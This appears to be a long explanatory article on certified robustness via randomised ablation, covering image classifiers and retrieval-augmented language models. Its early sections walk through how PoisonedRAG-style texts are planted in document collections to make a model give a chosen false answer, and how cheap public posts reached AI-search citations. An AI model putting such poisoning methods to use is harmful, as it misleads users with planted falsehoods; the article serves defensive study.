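# Randomised Ablation Certificates Against Poisoned Inputs: From Image Classifiers to Retrieval-Augmented Language Models

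## Poisoned inputs and what a robustness certificate promises

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine-learning system will give the same answer however an attacker alters its input, within a stated limit. Randomised ablation is one way to obtain such a proof. The system hides most of its input at random, answers from the fragment that remains, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. If an attacker controls only a few parts of the input, those parts appear in few of the fragments and can change few of the answers. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers in 2019 and later extended it to text, training data and language models that answer from retrieved documents.

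Suppose someone asks a search assistant for the name of the highest mountain, and the assistant fetches ten passages from the web. Nine are ordinary, and several of those name Mount Everest. An attacker wrote the tenth, which names Mount Fuji. The assistant passes all ten to a language model in one block, and the model may well reply "Mount Fuji". Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) use this false answer as an illustration in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. They focus on one bad passage in ten, reasoning that an attacker can rarely capture most of a search engine's top results. Each passage is a unit, meaning a part of the input that the system keeps or removes as a whole. Here the input has d = 10 units, and the attacker controls ρ = 1 of them.

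### How planted text reaches the model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages from a document collection. A retriever turns the question and every document into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and picks the few documents whose vectors are nearest to the question's. The system pastes those documents into a prompt along with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. This gives the model access to facts that are newer than its training data or private to one company. It also lets anyone who can write to the collection insert text into the prompt.

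Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, turned that observation into what is now the standard attack. The attacker picks a question ("Who is the CEO of OpenAI?") and a false answer ("Tim Cook"), then plants a text that must meet two conditions: the retriever must select it for that question, and the model must give the false answer after reading it. To meet the first condition, the text opens with an exact copy of the question, which makes it closely resemble the query. To meet the second, it continues with a passage of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that states the false answer as fact. The attacker needs no access to the retriever, the model or the other documents.

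The attack produced the false answer for 97% of the targeted questions in the Natural Questions benchmark, using five such texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones from Wikipedia. Both halves of the text contributed. Copies of the question alone filled the retrieved list but succeeded 3% of the time, while the false passage alone succeeded 69% of the time.

The 97% figure, however, comes from a test that heavily favoured the attacker. The system retrieved five texts per question and the attacker planted five, so planted texts made up about 96% of what the model read. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured 62% for the same attack on the same benchmark in their own set-up, and only 3% after they added a large number of correct passages to the collection. On the other hand, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against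 Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that manipulates answers with a single planted text per question. *Architecture Matters* (2026) notes that systems built on Claude resist planted texts markedly better than others. The balance between honest and planted passages seems to matter a good deal, and this balance is what the certificates count.

Zou and colleagues list malicious Wikipedia edits, fake news sites and company insiders as ways to plant text, and cite an estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, later tested live systems by publishing ordinary posts about a concept they had made up. Within seven days, 8 of the 10 AI-search platforms they monitored cited the posts. This was an easy case, because an invented concept has no genuine pages to compete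 with. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied topics that many pages already cover, such as restaurants and antivirus software, and simulated the edits to avoid polluting the web. Adding as few as 13 words to one frequently retrieved page put the attacker's chosen name into 38–51% of the reports for which the search had returned the altered text.

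Poisoning a document collection differs from two older forms of attack. In an adversarial-example attack, the attacker alters a single input when the model is used, for example by changing a few pixels of a photograph so that a classifier mistakes a dog for a cat. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training examples and so damages the trained model itself. PoisonedRAG plants text in the document collection without altering the training of either the model or the retriever. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that this text can persist across queries and sessions. For any single question, however, it corrupts only a few of the retrieved passages, which is why a method designed for corrupted pixels is relevant to retrieval.

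### Defences that failed, and what a proof adds

The obvious way to evaluate a defence is to run known attacks against it and report how often they succeed. This method has a poor record. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from a leading machine-learning conference. Most attacks on such classifiers follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the model's error. Seven of the nine defences only made the gradient useless to the attacker, and small changes to the input could still cause wrong answers. The researchers worked around this and broke six of the seven completely and the other in part.

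They had acted as adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design the attack against it. Reviewers soon came to expect such tests, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still circumvented thirteen more published defences whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same to twelve recent language-model defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

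Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that none does. A list of failed attacks cannot show that, because the next attack may be better, and an inventor who tests a defence with a weak attack will unknowingly overestimate it. A certificate fixes a budget, such as "at most one of the ten passages", and proves that the answer is the same for every input the attacker could produce within it. The proof holds whatever the corrupted passage contains and whatever the attacker knows about the system, so even an adaptive attacker who has read the defence's source code cannot change the answer without exceeding the budget.

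### Smoothing with Gaussian noise

It is very hard to prove anything of this kind directly about a large neural network. Exact methods check every possible alteration, and in 2019 they could handle only networks with about 100,000 activations, far too small for realistic image recognition. Randomised smoothing instead proves a guarantee about a majority vote among the network's predictions on randomly altered copies of the input, which doesn't require analysing the network itself.

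In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the version of randomised smoothing that later work builds on. The method starts with any classifier, called the base model. It makes many copies of an image and adds independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy. The base model then classifies each noisy copy. The whole procedure is called the smoothed model, and its answer is the class that the base model is most likely to return under the noise.

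Suppose an attacker now shifts the image slightly. The cloud of noisy copies shifts by the same amount, and if the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost entirely. Most noisy copies of the altered image could just as well have come from the original, so the vote shares can move only a little. To find out how little, Cohen and colleagues ask which base model, out of all those that would produce the observed vote, would lose its majority soonest. It turns out to be one whose boundary between the classes is flat and lies at right angles to the attacker's shift. If even that model keeps its majority, every other one does too. Write p_A for the probability of the leading class under noise and p_B for that of the runner-up. The answer then cannot change for any shift shorter than

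R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Shift length here means L2 distance: square the change in each pixel value, add the squares up and take the root. With pixel values between 0 and 1, noise of σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the formula gives R ≈ 0.64. A vote of 99% to 1% raises it to about 1.16.

The argument doesn't depend on how the base model works inside, so the method scales to large networks. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for such a network, so the system estimates it from a sample (100,000 noisy copies in most of the experiments) and puts a cautious lower bound into the formula. The certificate therefore holds with a chosen confidence, here 99.9%, rather than with certainty. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, the smoothed model classified 67% of test images correctly without any attack,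 and 49% correctly with a certificate of radius 0.5. Certifying larger radii lowered both figures. At radius 3.0, the certified share fell to 12% and ordinary accuracy to 44%.

### Small changes everywhere, large changes in a few places

Gaussian noise is a good defence against an attacker who changes every pixel by an amount too small to see, but a poor one against a planted passage. Cohen and colleagues note that an L2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness steps each, or a single pixel by the full 255. An attacker who flips ten pixel values from darkest to brightest covers a distance of √10, or about 3.2, which is beyond the radius at which only 12% of images kept a certificate. Noise strong enough to drown out such large local changes would also wipe out the rest of the picture.

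The natural measure for such an attacker is the L0 distance, which counts the units that differ between two inputs, regardless of how much each one differs. A pixel changed from grey to slightly lighter grey counts as one, and so does a pixel changed from black to white. No other measure seems suitable for words and passages, because an attacker who controls a passage can write anything in it, and adding a small amount of Gaussian noise to a paragraph of English has no obvious meaning.

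In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) kept the vote but deleted units instead of adding noise. Each sample keeps k of the d units, chosen uniformly at random, and hides the rest from the base model. A sample that leaves out all the altered units is identical before and after the attack, whatever the attacker put there. Counting such samples gives the bound.

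### What the guarantee covers

For L0 attacks, the certified radius of an input is the largest ρ for which the smoothed model's answer provably cannot change. The radius may differ between inputs, and some may have none. Certified accuracy is the share of test cases that the system answers correctly with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the answer. In an example modelled on one from Levine and Feizi, a system gets two of five images wrong and certifies the other three at radii of 1, 2 and 3 pixels. Its certified accuracy is 60% for a budget of one pixel, 40% for two and 20% for three, so a certified accuracy means very little without its budget.

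In that definition, "correctly" is judged against a test set, where the right answers are known. In use they are not known, and the certificate alone guarantees only that the answer stays the same. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) notes that, when training data has been tampered with, a certified prediction that is wrong would also have been wrong without the attacker. Similarly, if nine honest web pages repeat a popular error, a RAG system can return that error with a valid certificate.

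The guarantee is still worth having, partly because it applies whether the input received is clean or already altered, a difference the system can't detect. If the answer is the same for every input within ρ units of the one received, and the attacker replaced no more than ρ units, then the clean original is among those inputs and would have produced the same answer.

A certificate may be loose, meaning that the guarantee is true but weaker than the system's actual robustness. Cohen and colleagues give the extreme example of a base model that returns the same class for every image. No attack can change its answer, so the true radius is infinite. Yet after 100,000 unanimous votes, the cautious estimate of p_A is still only about 0.99993, and the formula certifies a radius of roughly 4σ. Certificates are also loose because the proof allows for the worst conceivable base model, which the real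 one seldom resembles. Looseness errs on the safe side, and more samples or a sharper proof can reduce it. It also means that a missing certificate is not evidence that an attack exists.

The other possibility is that the attacker or the deployment violates an assumption of the proof, so the guarantee does not apply. Suppose a system retrieves five passages and holds a certificate for ρ = 1, and an attacker plants five texts for the question, as Zou and colleagues did by default. The theorem remains correct but does not cover this attacker, so the user has no guarantee. Taking more samples or using a better formula would not help. Whether ρ = 1 is a reasonable assumption depends on who can publish where and on what the retriever lets through. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing vendor $14 and got 13 public posts about one invented topic, so anyone who relies on ρ = 1 needs a reason to think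 that the retriever will not return two such posts.

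## How random ablation of pixels yields a certified radius

Levine and Feizi keep k of an image's d pixels in each random sample and replace the others with the symbol NULL. NULL means the pixel's value is unknown, so it is distinct from black, which is an actual colour. For example, if a five-pixel image is 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and the sample keeps positions 2, 4 and 5, the base model receives NULL, 1, NULL, 0, 1.

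The base model returns class i on a random sample with probability p_i, and the smoothed model returns the class with the largest p_i. The samples can be very sparse. For 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, the setting that worked best kept 45 of the 784 pixels.

### How far an attacker can move the vote

Suppose an image has five pixels and each sample keeps two of them, which gives ten possible samples. If an attacker alters one pixel, that pixel appears in four of the samples, and the other six are unchanged. The base model gives the same answers for those six, so at most four of the ten votes can change, whatever value the attacker chooses for the pixel.

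The general statement has the same form. Let x be an image and x′ a version of it that differs in at most ρ pixels. For every class i,

|p_i(x′) − p_i(x)| ≤ Δ, where Δ = 1 − C(d−ρ, k) / C(d, k),

and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Δ is the contamination probability, the probability that a random sample contains at least one altered pixel. In the small example it is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4.

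To prove this, let T be the random set of positions that the sample keeps and D the set of positions that the attacker altered. Either T misses D entirely or it contains at least one position from D. Split the probability of class i accordingly:

p_i(x) = a + b and p_i(x′) = a′ + b′.

Here a is the probability that T does not intersect D and the base model returns class i on the sample from x, and b is the probability that T intersects D and the base model returns class i on that sample. The terms a′ and b′ are the same probabilities for x′.

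When T misses D, the two images agree at every position in T, so they produce the same sample and the base model gives the same answer. Hence a = a′, and subtracting one line from the other leaves

p_i(x′) − p_i(x) = b′ − b.

Both b and b′ are probabilities of events in which T hits D, so each lies between zero and the probability that T hits D. Their difference therefore can't exceed that probability. There are C(d, k) possible sets T. If the attacker altered exactly ρ pixels, C(d−ρ, k) of those sets use only unaltered positions, so the probability of a hit is Δ. If the attacker altered fewer pixels, the probability is smaller. The difference is therefore at most Δ in either case, which completes the proof.

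As with Gaussian noise, the base model's inner workings don't matter, as long as its answer depends only on the sample. The positions of the altered pixels don't matter either, because the count depends only on their number. By contrast, a method that verifies an ordinary network directly has to cover every set of pixels the attacker might pick. For five pixels of a 28 × 28 image, there are about 2.4 × 10¹² such sets (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026, *FocusBranch*).

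### From a bounded shift to a certificate

Let A be the class that leads on the image received, with probability p_A, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. After an attack on at most ρ pixels, class A still has a probability of at least p_A − Δ. If that is more than one half, no other class can have as much, and the smoothed model still returns A. The first test is therefore

p_A − Δ > 1/2.

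The second test looks at the runner-up as well. An attack can lower the leader by at most Δ and raise any rival by at most Δ, so A stays ahead if p_A − Δ > p_B + Δ, or

p_A − p_B > 2Δ.

Any image that passes the first test also passes the second, since the runner-up can have at most 1 − p_A. The reverse is not true when there are many classes. With Δ = 0.1, a class that wins 45% of the votes against a runner-up with 5% fails the first test, because 0.35 is below one half, but easily passes the second. Jia, Wang and colleagues later proved in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that the second test, after a small rounding correction, is the best possible without assumptions about the base model.

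Δ grows with ρ, the number of altered pixels. The certified radius is the largest ρ for which Δ passes the chosen test, found by computing Δ for ρ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the test fails. A pixel counts once, however many of its colour channels the attacker changes.

### Eight pixels of a handwritten digit

MNIST is a benchmark of small grey images of handwritten digits, each with d = 784 pixels. Take k = 45 and suppose the attacker alters ρ = 8 pixels. A sample is clean only if it hides all eight. It hides the first with probability 739/784, because 739 of the 784 positions are hidden. Given that, it hides the second with probability 738/783, and so on:

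C(776, 45) / C(784, 45) = (739/784) × (738/783) × … × (732/777) ≈ 0.622.

So about 62% of samples are clean and Δ ≈ 0.378. Under the first test, a certificate of eight pixels requires the leading class to receive more than 87.8% of the votes. The requirements for other budgets at the same k are as follows.

| Altered pixels (ρ) | Contamination probability (Δ) | Share of votes the leading class needs |
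|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | over 55.7% |
| 4 | 0.211 | over 71.1% |
| 8 | 0.378 | over 87.8% |
| 11 | 0.480 | over 98.0% |
| 12 | 0.511 | no share is enough |

The method can certify robustness to at most eleven altered pixels. With twelve, more than half of all samples contain at least one altered pixel, and the proof allows for the possibility that the base model changes its answer on every such sample, even if the vote on the original image was unanimous. The second test has the same limit, because the lead can't be larger than 1 and 2Δ already exceeds 1 at twelve pixels. A better base model or more samples would not raise this limit.

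The only way to raise the limit on the certified radius is to keep fewer pixels. When k and ρ are small compared with d, the chance that a sample is clean is roughly (1 − k/d)^ρ, which falls to one half at about ρ = 0.69 · d/k. Halving k, the number of pixels the base model sees, therefore roughly doubles the largest radius the method could certify.

### Estimating the vote from samples

There are more than 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels from 784, so nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Levine and Feizi instead use the sampling procedure that Cohen and colleagues designed for Gaussian noise. First, the system draws 1,000 ablated samples and takes the class the base model returns most often as the candidate. It then draws 10,000 fresh samples, counts how often the model returns the candidate, and uses that count to compute a lower bound on the candidate's true probability.

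The second set of samples has to be fresh because the class that wins the first count does so partly by luck. If two classes are equally likely, one will still come out ahead in the first 1,000 draws, and its share of those draws will overstate its true probability. A bound computed from the same draws would include the same error. Fresh draws are independent of the choice of candidate, so an ordinary confidence bound for a proportion is valid.

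The bound holds with confidence 1 − α, and the experiments use α = 0.05. For the eight-pixel certificate above, a count of 8,782 out of 10,000 would only just match the required share, and the true probability could easily be lower. The candidate needs about 8,840 votes to bring the lower bound above the threshold. If all 10,000 samples agree, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/10,000), or about 0.9997, which exceeds the 98.0% required for the full eleven pixels. Sampling therefore reduces the certified radius rather little here. With Gaussian noise, the formula sets no maximum radius, so the number of samples limits it when the vote is unanimous.

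Sampling is also why the experiments use the first test rather than the second. The first test needs a bound on only one probability, and the procedure treats all the remaining votes as belonging to a single rival class. The second needs an upper bound for every other class, and all of these bounds must hold at once with a total failure probability of α. With a thousand classes, each bound has to be looser, which can cancel the second test's advantage.

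If the lower bound does not exceed one half, the system abstains from certifying. A separate procedure makes predictions by counting the votes for the two leading classes. It returns the leader only if the gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance, and otherwise abstains. On MNIST, this procedure abstained on 0.45% of test images with k = 45 and on 5.65% with k = 5, where the votes were much more scattered.

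For any given image, the chance that sampling error causes a false certificate is at most 5%. Levine and Feizi repeated the MNIST and ImageNet certifications at their best values of k with 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence. The median radii stayed the same, so the choice of α seems to matter little in practice.

The certificate applies to the smoothed model, which is defined by exact probabilities, but a deployed system estimates those probabilities from a finite number of samples. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can still push the top class's probability down to just above one half and a rival's up to just below it. The smoothed model's prediction stays the same, but the sampling procedure can no longer distinguish the two classes and will often abstain. An operator who counts abstention as a failure has to certify a smaller radius,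 within which the top class keeps a clear margin.

The draws must also be independent of the attack. The attacker may know k, the base model and the number of samples. But if the system reused a fixed list of positions, an attacker who had seen the list could alter the pixels that appear most often, and the confidence calculation would no longer apply.

Every answer requires many runs of the base model. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 noisy copies on a single graphics card. Prediction alone took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

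### How to show that a pixel is missing

Most image classifiers at the time were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a complete grid of numbers, so NULL needs a numerical code. Levine and Feizi represent a grey value s between 0 and 1 by the pair (s, 1 − s), so white is (1, 0), black is (0, 1) and mid-grey is (0.5, 0.5). A missing pixel is (0, 0). Because the two numbers add up to one for every real shade, (0, 0) can't be mistaken for any of them, and it doesn't resemble one shade more than another. The same rule gives colour images six channels instead of three.

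A simpler code, which filled the missing pixels with the average pixel value of the training set, a shade of grey, did nearly as well. On MNIST, the median certified radius fell from 8 to 7 and accuracy from 96.7% to 96.3%. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, the median stayed at 7. The researchers' explanation is that few real MNIST pixels are that shade of grey, so it is still possible to see which pixels are missing.

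The proof allows any encoding of the ablated pixels, provided that the sample depends only on the pixels it keeps. Filling the gaps with the average of the training set satisfies this condition, but filling them with the average of the image under attack would not, because an altered pixel would then affect the fill colour of every sample, including those that hide it. Adjusting an image's brightness before ablating it can break the condition in the same way. Such a mistake would be easy to make and would void the certificate without any visible sign.

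The code for ablated pixels matters a great deal for accuracy if the base model has never seen incomplete images. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and tested a standard convolutional network trained on whole pictures. The network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle or a jigsaw puzzle, depending on the pattern of the patches. By the time a quarter of an image was black, the network was relying mainly on the pattern of black squares, and its changed predictions were largely unrelated to the original class.

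Retraining the network on images with half the patches missing reduced this effect considerably. Jain and colleagues also tested vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a list, so patches can be deleted without putting anything in their place. These models kept their original answers much longer as patches were removed, with no retraining. The experiment removed whole patches rather than scattered single pixels, so it does not directly test pixel ablation, but it suggests that the difficulty comes from having to fill the gaps.

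### Training the base model on fragments

The bound on the vote holds regardless of how the base model was trained. But a model trained only on complete pictures would give scattered answers to samples with 45 visible pixels, so no class would reach the required share and nothing could be certified. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about Gaussian noise. Because natural images and heavily noised ones hardly overlap, ordinary training includes no examples of the inputs the base model will receive. Levine and Feizi therefore train on ablated images, using the same k as at test time.

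Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) had already shown, in *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, that a network can learn to classify images from a small fraction of their content. They trained and tested a network on CIFAR-10 images from which they had dropped 90% of the colour values at random. It classified 81.1% of them correctly, and 83.0% if the share of dropped values varied during training, compared with 93.9% for the same type of network on complete images. They attribute this to redundancy. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so most of what a missing pixel would have contributed is still visible next to it. Their system also averaged its output over ten random samples to resist attacks on a few pixels, but they did not prove that it was robust to such attacks.

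Training on fragments did not prevent overfitting, the tendency of a network to memorise its training examples. With k = 75 on CIFAR-10, the base model classified 99.3% of ablated training images correctly but only 74.1% of ablated test images. Levine and Feizi had not expected this, since the network was never trained on a complete picture and probably never on the same fragment twice. Voting recovers part of the loss. The smoothed model reached 78.3% on the same test images, because the vote can still classify an image correctly when the base model is wrong on 40% of its ablated samples. The certificate benefits less because it requires a large majority, not just a lead. Better training would therefore enlarge the certified radii without changing the mathematics.

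### How many pixels to keep

The choice of k determines both how accurate the system is and how much it can certify. The usual measure of the second is the median certified radius, the largest ρ at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. Misclassified images count as failures in this calculation.

The next table gives Levine and Feizi's MNIST results for some of the values of k they tried. The last column gives the largest radius possible if every sample agreed, calculated from the formula for Δ.

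| Pixels kept (k) | Accuracy without attack | Median certified radius | Ceiling on the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.9% | 0 | 52 |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 26 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 7 | 17 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
| 60 | 97.8% | 7 | 8 |
| 80 | 98.4% | 5 | 6 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |

As k grows, the radius rises and then falls because k has two opposing effects. A sample with more pixels is easier to classify, which raises p_A, but it is also more likely to contain an altered pixel, which raises Δ. At k = 20, a certificate for eight pixels requires only 69% of the votes, but on the typical image the top class receives less than that. At k = 45, it requires 88%, and more than half of all test images meet this threshold. Beyond that, p_A has little room to rise because the base model already classifies the great majority of samples correctly, while Δ keeps growing. At k = 100, eight altered pixels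 would appear in two thirds of the samples, so even a unanimous vote could not certify the image against them.

The median thus falls on each side of the peak for a different reason. For small k it is far below the ceiling, and a better base model would raise it a great deal. For large k it is only one pixel below the ceiling, so any substantial increase would require hiding more pixels.

CIFAR-10 shows the same pattern, but with a larger loss of accuracy. The median radius is 6 pixels when the samples keep k = 25 of the 1,024 pixels, 7 pixels for k = 50 or 75, and 4 pixels for k = 150, the largest radius possible at that setting. Accuracy rises from 68.4% at k = 25 to 85.2% at k = 150, while an unprotected network of the same type reaches 93.0%. At k = 75, accuracy is about 15 percentage points below that of the unprotected network, compared with a loss of two to three points at the best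 setting on MNIST. Levine and Feizi suggest that CIFAR-10 is harder because its pictures are both complex and low in resolution, so each pixel carries a lot of information about the class.

ImageNet photographs have 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, and the method could hide about 98% of each picture. The test used 400 images. The ceiling in this table again follows from the formula.

| Pixels kept (k) | Accuracy without attack | Median radius, all images | Median radius, correctly certified images | Ceiling on the radius |
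|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.8% | 0 | 63 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 | 33 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 | 16 | 17 |

The main result is a median certificate of 16 pixels at 61.0% accuracy. An unprotected network of the same type classifies 76.2% of ImageNet correctly, so accuracy again drops by about 15 points. The median over all images is a poor summary when nearly 40% of them are misclassified, because it falls among the correctly classified images with the smallest certificates. At k = 500, barely more than half of the images are classified correctly, and the median is 0 even though the typical correctly classified image has a certificate of 63 pixels.

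Among images certified for the right class, the radius decreases as k grows, and in each case it lies close to the ceiling. At k = 1,000, a radius of 33 requires more than 98.5% of the samples to agree, and half of these images achieved it. When the network recognises a photograph well from fragments, the proof limits the certificate more than the base model does, because the proof assumes that every contaminated sample is lost.

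Sixteen or 33 pixels out of 50,176 is still a tiny part of a picture, and a sticker on a road sign would cover far more. The size of the certificate depends on k/d, the fraction of pixels left visible. At the best setting, this was 5.7% for MNIST digits and 2.0% for ImageNet photographs. Certificates could be larger for kinds of input that remain understandable with an even smaller fraction visible, but an input that needs most of its parts would allow hardly any certification.

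### Hiding pixels openly or replacing them with noise

At about the same time, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, developed a different certificate against an attacker who changes a few pixels. Each pixel keeps its value with a fixed probability κ and is otherwise replaced with a different value chosen at random. Because the scheme doesn't use a NULL value, the base model receives a complete image with no indication of which pixels are genuine and which are noise.

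Against this kind of attacker, replacing whole pixels gave a median certified radius of 4 pixels on MNIST, with 52.4% of test images certified at that radius. Gaussian noise gave 2 in the same comparison, and ablation gave 8. Lee and colleagues used slightly different images, having first reduced every pixel to black or white. If anything, this should have made their task easier, because their attacker could only flip a pixel and not choose its shade.

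The gap was wider on ImageNet, where the median certified radius was 1 for Lee and colleagues' method and 16 for ablation. The units also differ, because Lee and colleagues count the red, green and blue values of a pixel separately. 53.8% of their images had a certificate for a change to one such value, whereas the 16 pixels certified by ablation may change in all three colours.

The reason for the gap is easiest to see with black-and-white pixels. If each pixel keeps its value with probability one half and flips otherwise, the resulting image contains no information about the original, even though half of its pixels are unchanged on average. If the system instead hides half of the pixels of an MNIST digit and marks them as missing, the base model can rely completely on the other 392. About the same number of pixels survive in both cases, but under random replacement the base model has no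 way to identify them.

Levine and Feizi quantify this for ImageNet-sized images, which have 150,528 separate 8-bit colour values. They fix the share of votes at 59.6%, which certifies one altered value in Lee and colleagues' scheme when κ = 0.1 and about 15,050 values survive on average. Ablation certifies the same change with the same share of votes if it keeps 14,521 values. They then calculate the mutual information between the sample and the original image, which measures how many bits of the original one learns from seeing the sample. It is 116,168 bits for ablation (8 for each value kept) and about 50,590 bits for random replacement. The calculation assumes that all possible images are equally likely, which is far from true of photographs, so the ratio is only illustrative. The MNIST experiment with grey filling is consistent with this comparison, since the substitute colour did little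 harm as long as the missing pixels remained recognisable as missing.

Marking the missing pixels also simplifies the proof. Under random replacement, an altered pixel may return to its original value, and an unaltered one may take the value the attacker chose. Every noisy image could therefore have come from either the clean or the altered picture, and computing the certificate requires sorting all noisy images by the ratio of their probabilities under the two. For ImageNet, this took about four days of exact integer arithmetic for each setting of κ and each radius, although the results can be reused for any image of that size. With ablation, a sample either contains an altered pixel or is identical to the clean one, so Δ can be calculated from a single ratio.

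Later methods have certified more than the original eight pixels on MNIST. Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, list a median radius of 10 for Jia and colleagues' refinement of ablation and 12 for a scheme that divides the pixels into fixed groups and takes a vote across them. Their own classifier, which measures how many pixels separate an image from box-shaped regions learned for each class, reaches 13 without random sampling, but they had trouble training it on more complicated images.

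## How tight the pixel certificate is and what would enlarge it

On MNIST, at least half of all test images have a certificate of 8 pixels or more. Levine and Feizi also attacked the smoothed model these certificates apply to, and the attack needed a median of 31 pixels. The true robustness of a typical image lies somewhere between the two, but the experiment doesn't show where. The attack may have been weak, in which case a better one might succeed with 9 pixels, or the certificate may be loose, in which case the model might withstand changes to 30.

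### The attack that needed 31 pixels

Levine and Feizi used the Pointwise attack, a black-box method that needs only the classifier's output. It adds black and white specks to the image until the classifier gets it wrong, then restores the altered pixels one at a time for as long as the image stays misclassified. The pixels still altered at the end are a small set that causes an error, though not necessarily the smallest. They kept the best of ten random starts for each image. Every query to the smoothed model took 10,000 ablated samples, so they attacked only 275 images. They counted an abstention as a success for the attacker. The attacked images therefore lie on the boundary between two classes, and forcing a definite wrong answer would probably take more pixels.

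They avoided gradient-based attacks because the smoothed model has no usable gradient. The base model casts whole votes, and a slight change to a pixel usually changes none of them. The Pointwise attack also allowed a comparison with published figures. In those figures, it had to change a median of 9 pixels to fool an unprotected network and 22 to fool the best earlier defence in the comparison, a black-and-white version of Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), which compares an image with a learned model of each digit.

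When 31 pixels are altered and k = 45, about 85% of the samples contain at least one altered pixel, and the proof assumes that the attacker can change the votes of all these samples. But the average sample contains fewer than two altered pixels (45 × 31/784 ≈ 1.8) and more than 43 genuine ones. If the attack had turned every contaminated sample into a vote for the same wrong digit, 12 altered pixels would have been enough to change the prediction. The base model evidently classified many contaminated samples correctly, though it might have misclassified more if the attacker had chosen the pixels better.

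*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) gives some reason to suspect this. It describes a stronger black-box attack based on random search, which sets randomly chosen pixels to extreme colours, then repeatedly swaps some of them for others, keeping a swap only if the correct class's lead shrinks. With 50 pixels out of 50,176, the attack left two ordinary ImageNet networks wrong on 98.2% and 95.8% of the test images. With 12 pixels on MNIST, the Pointwise attack raised the error of ABS to 31%, and Sparse-RS raised it to 55%. For the black-and-white version of ABS, the figures were 23% and 51%. So ABS, which had seemed to withstand a median of 22 pixels, really withstood about 12 at most. A fall of the same proportion would bring ablation's 31 pixels down to about 17, still twice the certificate.

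Nobody seems to have published that test. Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, wanted to run Sparse-RS against ablation but could not. The amount of computation alone is a serious obstacle. Croce and colleagues set a limit of 10,000 queries per image on ImageNet, and at 10,000 samples per query that would mean 100 million runs of the base model for each image. Beliaev and colleagues report that the robustness of ablation vanishes when altered pixels may take values outside the normal range from black to white. This can only be true of robustness beyond what the certificate guarantees, since the proof puts no limit on the value of an altered pixel.

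Gradient attacks have also become possible. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) replaced the base model's whole votes with its graded scores, which have a gradient, and attacked that substitute. Every certificate held on the 500 CIFAR-10 images they tested. However, their attacker altered a square patch rather than scattered pixels, so we still don't know how tight the 31-pixel upper limit is.

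### The largest radius that the vote can prove

The certificate's side of the gap is better understood. Jia and colleagues asked whether a better proof could certify a larger radius from the same vote. They grouped all the possible ablated samples by whether the clean image, the attacked image or both could produce them. A sample that contains none of the altered positions can come from either image. A sample that contains an altered position shows either the original value or the attacker's, so it can come from only one. The samples that only one image can produce make up a share Δ of that image's total.

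Suppose class A receives a share p_A of the vote on the clean image. Many base models would produce that share, and the proof has to hold for the one that leaves A worst off after the attack. That model returns A on every sample that only the clean image can produce. These samples make up a share Δ of the total, and the attack removes them, so A keeps only its votes from samples that both images can produce, a share of p_A − Δ. A rival B gains most when its whole share p_B comes from the common samples and the base model also returns B on every sample that only the attacked image can produce, which raises B's share to p_B + Δ.

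By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about distinguishing two probability distributions, no base model can do more damage than this. The worst base model fills its quota of samples in order of the ratio of their probabilities under the two images. With Gaussian noise this ratio varies continuously, but here there are only three cases: a sample is impossible under one image, impossible under the other, or equally likely under both.

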